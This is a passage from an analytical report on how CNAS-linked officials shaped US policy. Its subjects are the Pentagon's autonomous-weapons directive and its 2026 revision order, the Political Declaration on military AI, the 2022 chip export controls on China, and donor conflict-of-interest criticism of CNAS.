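| Advice to reviewers | No standing body | A working group of officials from across the department |
| AI | No separate rules | The Pentagon's five AI principles from 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable |
| Exempt defenses | Crewed bases and vehicles; no selecting humans as targets | Uncrewed vehicles and vessels too; objects only |
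| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Changes to an approved weapon | More testing | More testing, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Urgent waiver | Never covers the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its radio link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review even without the old rule. The military services must still conduct legal reviews under another part of the directive, which the waiver doesn't cover. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does loosen the rules, which is useful for a military about to buy thousands of these vehicles. Because software changes so often, the new review for modified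 weapons tightens the rules substantially.

There is little sign that Horowitz's CNAS work shaped the 2023 directive. The directive kept the words "select and engage" and did not adopt the 2015 test of whether a person had decided on specific targets. Its requirements for training, testing and informed operators do resemble the paper on meaningful human control, but they were already in the 2012 directive, which Scharre had helped to write before he joined CNAS. The resemblance therefore partly reflects the Pentagon's own earlier thinking.

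Horowitz's office mainly added procedure. That could matter a good deal, because program managers had been unsure which weapons needed approval. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed one that qualified or, as the publication noted, the department had granted waivers. After the update, DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months whether any reviews had taken place, and the Pentagon would not discuss them.

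### From confidence-building to diplomacy

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, three weeks after the new directive took effect. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, conduct legal reviews and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. The promises aren't legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024.

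Horowitz promoted the declaration from his Pentagon post, and in a 2021 report he and Scharre had called for international norms of roughly this kind. The declaration's wording, however, comes from principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The phrase "explicit, well-defined uses" repeats the principle on reliability, and the passage on switching off systems that behave in unintended ways closely follows the principle on governability. Mark Esper adopted those principles as Trump's Secretary of Defense, on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts. The declaration also did not achieve the main aim of the 2021 report, which concerned rival countries. China and Russia did not endorse it, and there is still no agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles.

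The match is closer on nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Horowitz and Scharre had recommended this commitment, and China was the most important rival to make it. But Horowitz had left the Pentagon by then, and the White House could have taken the idea from many other sources. The National Security Commission on AI, with Work as vice-chair, recommended in March 2021 that Washington seek such a promise from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France made their own in 2022, and the Pentagon's nuclear review that year repeated it.

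The February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration also had a nuclear clause, which the State Department dropped from the final text that November. No public evidence ties the Lima statement to the CNAS report. The evidence supports little more than that Horowitz and Scharre described a sensible step early and may have helped make it familiar to officials.

### The case against the directive

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the danger. It wants governments to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and the directive bans neither. The directive allows autonomous weapons designed to attack people if senior officials review and approve them, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

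Horowitz agreed with much of this description. He told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," and he has often corrected people who believe that it requires a human "in the loop," which it never did. Human Rights Watch hadn't made that common mistake. It objected that the Pentagon had left such weapons legal.

The better defense of the directive is that a flat ban would be hard to write. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would disable the guns that protect ships from missiles, because crews have only seconds to react. Human Rights Watch could accept an exception for those guns and still object to autonomous weapons that target people. Against that narrower ban, the Pentagon's argument depends on trust in its reviewers, and outsiders have had almost no information by which to judge them. In the defense authorization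 act for 2024, Congress required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and in the act for 2025 it required yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

### The revision ordered in 2026

A directive is also easy to replace. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. The update must fit a policy that calls for faster AI adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers," but also for reliable and controllable systems. CSIS described the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 version already had a five-year cycle, though an annual review is much more demanding.

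The deadline passed on September 3. The government had not published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can yet say what will change.

The memorandum also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Congress had put a similar principle into the 2025 defense act as a statement of policy, which Trump's memorandum cannot repeal.

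Elbridge Colby, who once ran CNAS's defense program, has a large say in the revision. As Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, he heads the office that issued the 2023 text. He also receives every request for senior review and appoints the chair of the working group. His writing at CNAS was mostly about China, space and nuclear strategy, so it gives few clues to his views on autonomous weapons. Alexander Velez-Green, who joined the policy office in 2025, wrote a 2019 paper with Horowitz and Scharre on the dangers of autonomy in nuclear forces. The White House ordered the revision, so neither man's past at CNAS explains it.

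Colby may not be the main person pushing for the rewrite inside the Pentagon either. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum and copied the Pentagon's research chief and the general in charge of its autonomous warfare group, but not Colby. Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a badly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country to make that ally close its bases to American forces.

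Outside analysts want the revision to settle what counts as a weapon. The 2023 text covers only weapon systems, which probably leaves out software like Maven that recommends targets. CSIS argues that the directive should cover any software able to select and engage targets without a human, even if it only commands the drones that fire. Just Security would keep the existing definitions and explain how they apply to such systems. CSIS has the stronger case, since reviewing each drone would reveal little about a program that directs a thousand of them.

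The planned Autonomous Warfare Command creates another gap in the rules. According to Vincent, its organizers plan to discuss buying powers with Congress by the end of December. The directive makes the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. Other combatant commands have duties only when they use the weapons, so a command that bought its own drones would need to be added to the organizations responsible for submitting them.

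Congress may write the rules itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense act on June 10, five days after Trump's memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

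The draft has no legal force unless both chambers pass it. Even then, enforcement would be a problem because it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The draft would go further than the directive in one respect, by requiring weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or stop them. The Army's hypothetical drone could pass both of today's reviews and then fly into an area where the enemy jams every radio signal. Under a strict reading of the Senate text, the Army would have to show how anyone could call it back.

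## Campbell, Ratner and Kahl: China policy, chip controls and CNAS's donors

In the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress ordered an independent assessment of what the United States needed in Asia to carry out the Pentagon's new defense strategy, with particular attention to bases and alliances. Ely Ratner led the assessment for CNAS, which delivered it to the Pentagon on December 6, 2019 (CNAS 2019). By early 2021, Ratner and at least four of his co-authors were working for Joe Biden. Kurt Campbell and Colin Kahl also took senior posts but had not written any of the assessment.

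### What the study asked for

In *Rising to the China Challenge* (2019), Ratner, Kliman and colleagues went well beyond the question Congress had asked. They didn't expect the contest with China to be mainly military, so they made nearly a hundred recommendations to the whole government, on subjects from missile stocks to blockchain research.

Their AI proposals focused mostly on resources for researchers. They wanted the government to release more data suitable for machine learning and to pay for cloud computing for university scientists, who can't afford as much of it as companies can. They also proposed a new interagency committee to work on AI standards and ways to measure progress, and they wanted American officials to discuss norms for AI with Beijing.

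Federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to 0.7 percent in 2018, and the study called for a return to the old level. It set a target of 4 percent of GDP by 2030 for public and private research spending together, up from 2.8 percent. In 2018, 199,000 people had applied for 85,000 H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners. The study recommended that Congress raise the cap and abolish it for people with advanced degrees. But it also recommended stricter screening of Chinese applicants and no student or exchange visas for anyone the Chinese military employed, funded or sponsored.

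The most specific proposals were about semiconductors. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made 90 percent of the world's chipmaking machines, and China could not build an advanced chip industry without those machines. Ratner and his co-authors therefore wanted "broad restrictions" on selling them to China, and matching controls from allies. They accepted that American toolmakers would lose money they might have spent on research, and proposed that the government replace some of it.

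But they wrote that controls on finished chips should be "rare and targeted" and aimed at companies such as Huawei. They argued that China's dependence on foreign chips gave Washington leverage, and noted that blacklisting Huawei and others had already made Beijing more eager to produce its own. They also thought moving chip production to the United States would be "prohibitively expensive even with potential government subsidies," and suggested sharing the cost of new factories with allies. Less than three years later, Congress subsidized American chip factories through the CHIPS Act.

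### Ratner and Kahl at the Pentagon

Ratner's first job under Biden was to run a 15-member task force on how the Pentagon was handling China. The group sent standard questions throughout the department and conducted hundreds of interviews, according to a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. The task force gave Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin its first findings in April 2021, and he announced several China initiatives in June. The study argues that the task force succeeded in showing a department used to fighting terrorists that Austin was serious about China, but that it also set a bad precedent by rewarding officials for doing more about China without asking how much would be enough.

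As assistant secretary, Ratner dealt mainly with allies and bases. During his tenure, American forces gained access to four more sites in the Philippines, and the Marines stationed a new kind of regiment in Japan. AI was a small part of this work. Kathleen Hicks ran the Replicator drone program, and the White House and the Commerce Department made the main decisions on chips.

Kahl had more authority over AI, but his work at CNAS had been about the Middle East. His most direct contribution to AI policy as Under Secretary of Defense for Policy was overseeing the office where Michael Horowitz rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons.

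His organization also produced the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which treated China as the Pentagon's "pacing challenge," the rival against which it measures its own forces. Russia, by contrast, could not dominate the world but could blow it up, Kahl told the Carnegie Endowment. The strategy's central idea was "integrated deterrence," but officials disagreed about whether that meant integrating different kinds of weapons, allies, or economic and diplomatic pressure as well. The strategy described the Pentagon as a "fast-follower" in fields where commercial companies were ahead, including AI and autonomy.

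CNAS had tried to influence this strategy. Before joining the Pentagon, Susanna Blume ran a series of 25 papers meant for the people who would draft it, according to CNAS. At the Pentagon, she worked in the cost assessment office, not Kahl's. The strategy's focus on China carried over from the Trump administration's 2018 strategy, so that focus alone isn't evidence that anyone followed CNAS's advice.

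### Campbell's alliances

Ratner's team had proposed that a deputy assistant to the president coordinate China policy across the government. Campbell took a White House post of that rank in January 2021, covering the whole Indo-Pacific. The post closely matched the proposal, but the White House created it for Campbell personally and did not replace him when he left for the State Department in February 2024.

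He used the job mostly to build groups of allies. He persuaded Biden to hold an early summit of the Quad, which brings together the United States, Australia, India and Japan. India did not want the Quad to discuss regional security, so the four governments worked on technology, health and infrastructure.

Campbell also helped negotiate AUKUS, the 2021 agreement under which the United States and Britain will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar 2, covers AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. In April 2023 the three countries tested a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles in England, using shared AI to find and track targets. They later agreed to use common algorithms on their patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys. Congress made such projects easier in December 2023 by exempting Australia from most American export licensing, which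 applies to software and technical data as well as hardware.

The 2019 study had called for closer work on technology with allies, but it had little influence on AUKUS, which was mainly a submarine deal, with Pillar 2 as the smaller part. Australia wanted the submarines, had discussed nuclear cooperation with the first Trump administration, and sent its intelligence chief to Washington in April 2021 to press the case.

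The US and China held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Campbell was Deputy Secretary of State. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (NSC) and Seth Center, a State Department technology envoy, led the American side. Biden and Xi Jinping's statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed that November. Campbell did not run the talks, but his years of arguing for a harder line on China shaped the context for them.

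### The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to the hardware used for advanced AI. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations. Part of the policy had become public five weeks earlier, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the government had blocked sales of their best AI chips to China.

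Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, explained the rules at a CNAS event later that month. The transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), covers four main restrictions:

- **Chips.** Companies needed a license to sell China the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers. This applied to chips made abroad with American technology too, so a Chinese company could not design one and have it made in Taiwan.
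- **Machines.** Exporters needed a license for tools that make advanced chips, including processors at 14 nanometers or below. Chinese-owned factories could expect a refusal, while foreign-owned factories in China would get a case-by-case decision.
- **Parts.** The rules also covered components that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines.
- **People.** American citizens and permanent residents could not help Chinese factories produce advanced chips without a license. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that much of the early attention went to this provision.

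China could still make and import the older chips that go into cars and washing machines.

The main push came from the NSC's technology staff, which was separate from Campbell's group. Chhabra led it, and Jason Matheny oversaw technology policy more broadly. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had been developing proposals for chip controls since the first Trump administration. Chris McGuire, who worked out where China depended most on foreign suppliers, had been a research director at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Ambrose also names Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, as an architect of the policy.

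They believed that AI systems would keep improving as developers used more computing power, so a small restriction early on could have a large effect later. The older approach was to stay about two chip generations ahead of China. The NSC staff thought this would stop working, because a developer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that the new goal was "as large a lead as possible," according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

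The Treasury resisted the plan, arguing that China would catch up anyway and that a China still dependent on American chips would be easier to bargain with. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward the same view. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC staff. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied hard against the controls. Officials had a first version ready by late 2021, but Biden's advisers argued over it for most of 2022. China's angry reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 made it easier to go ahead.

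The final rules match only part of what CNAS had proposed in 2019.

| Subject | CNAS study, 2019 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Broad restrictions | Restrictions on machines for advanced chips |
| Finished chips | Rare controls on particular companies | Controls on the most powerful chips for all of China |
| Parts for machines | No proposal | Restricted |
| American workers | No proposal | Restricted |
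| Allies | Negotiate matching controls at the same time | Act first, with negotiations still under way |

The second row matters most for AI. Ratner and his co-authors had wanted sales of most chips to China to continue, for much the same reason that the Treasury later gave. The NSC staff rejected that reasoning. CNAS moved closer to the eventual policy on September 19, 2022, when it published a report that called for deeper controls on chipmaking machines and their parts (CNAS 2022). But officials had drafted the first version of the rules many months earlier, and the rules came out less than three weeks after the report.

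CNAS's best claim to influence rests on Peter Harrell, who co-wrote the study and became an NSC senior director for international economics. The NSC's economics staff helped McGuire and Chhabra identify China's weak points and find the legal powers to exploit them. Elizabeth Rosenberg, who also co-wrote the study, went to the Treasury, the main opponent of the controls, though she may not have shared its view. People from CNAS therefore worked in departments on both sides of the argument.

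Estevez also told the CNAS audience that before taking the Commerce job he had called Martijn Rasser, who also co-wrote the study, because Rasser had written about the importance of the department's export control bureau. The call shows that CNAS had access to the official who would issue the rules, but not that it changed them. Rasser later defended the policy in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), which argued that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws.

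The Carnegie Endowment names CSET and the AI commission as sources of the ideas behind the controls, but not CNAS. Carnegie acknowledges that former officials may exaggerate their own part in such interviews, but it also thanks Campbell, Ratner, Kahl and Harrell for their help, so CNAS's alumni had a chance to give their side. The controls would very probably have happened without CNAS, which was an early advocate of restricting chipmaking machines but had advised against broad limits on chips.

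The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, but Donald Trump has loosened the limits on chips. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that specialist staff were leaving the Commerce Department and that trade talks had taken priority over export controls.

### The donors

Three weeks after Biden took office, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks the backgrounds of federal appointees, published *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), which announced a study by Brett Heinz and Erica Jung. Heinz and Jung argued that CNAS had repeatedly recommended policies that would make money for its donors or otherwise benefit them, often without disclosing the connection. They found it alarming that Biden had hired so many people from CNAS.

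In Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS*, Heinz counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the administration. CNAS's own list from January 2021 names 11 people, only four of whom were leaving jobs on its staff. The others were board members, part-time fellows or former employees, including Kahl, who had left years before.

According to the same article, CNAS received more from defense contractors between 2014 and 2019 than any of the other 49 large think tanks reviewed by the Center for International Policy. Heinz and Jung identified 29 defense companies among its donors, of which Northrop Grumman gave by far the most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, banks and oil companies also gave money.

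Heinz and Jung's main examples concern particular products or laws:

- **The B-21 bomber.** In 2018 a CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy another 50 to 75 of these aircraft. Northrop Grumman makes them, and the order would have been worth $33 billion to $49 billion. The report did not mention that the company was a donor.
- **Armed drones.** The United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the international agreement that limits exports of missiles and large drones. With the Emirati embassy's approval, CNAS then published some of the findings in a report that urged the Trump administration to loosen restrictions on drone exports. It did not disclose the payment. The Emirates were fighting in Yemen at the time.
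- **Military contractors.** Two senior CNAS officials praised the work of private contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan in a 2009 report. CNAS was taking money from some of those companies, including KBR and DynCorp, and the report did not say so.

Heinz also cited oil in his article. In 2015 Rosenberg co-wrote a CNAS report in favor of ending the ban on American crude oil exports, and Michèle Flournoy made the same case to the Senate. BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell, all CNAS donors, lobbied Congress on the ban. The 2019 China study also supported free trade in oil and gas. Critics have also raised Taiwan, because its representative office in Washington has given money to CNAS and the China study urged closer diplomatic and security ties with the island.

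CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres" to its policy on intellectual independence. Under that policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control over its work and publishes a list of its donors every year, which it pointed Heinz to. The list is only a partial answer. Readers of the bomber report could have looked up Northrop Grumman on the website, but few readers do that, and one sentence in the report would have told them it was a donor. The list also doesn't show which research a foreign government paid for.

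Flournoy said in 2014 that "every funder has intent" and that a think tank has to keep a donor's bias out of its analysis. According to the Revolving Door Project, CNAS's leaders saw no conflict in taking defense money while writing about defense in general, but accepted that writing about a donor's specific product creates one. By that standard, the bomber report needed a disclosure. CNAS had still not added one almost four months after Heinz and Jung identified the conflict.

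It is much harder to establish whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Heinz himself asks whether companies fund CNAS because they already agree with it or whether CNAS agrees with them because they pay. The Air Force also wanted the B-21, and support for Taiwan had long been common in both parties. A think tank that favors a large military and close alliances will attract arms makers without changing its views. Evidence that an author altered a draft after a donor objected would be closer to proof of influence, and none of these examples includes that.

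The Emirati case comes closest, because a government paid for work on a rule it wanted changed and its embassy approved publication. Even so, the authors may have believed what they wrote. But CNAS did not give readers the fact they most needed to judge the argument, which is a serious failing whether or not the money changed the text.

None of the examples concerns AI. The drones in the Emirati case were weapons that people flew by remote control, and the dispute was over who could buy them. But the AI proposals in the 2019 study raise a similar question about technology companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and hire many engineers on H-1B visas, so they stood to gain from federal money for researchers' cloud computing and from a higher visa cap. Universities also wanted both. The study's main proposal on chips, however, would have reduced American toolmakers' sales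 in China.
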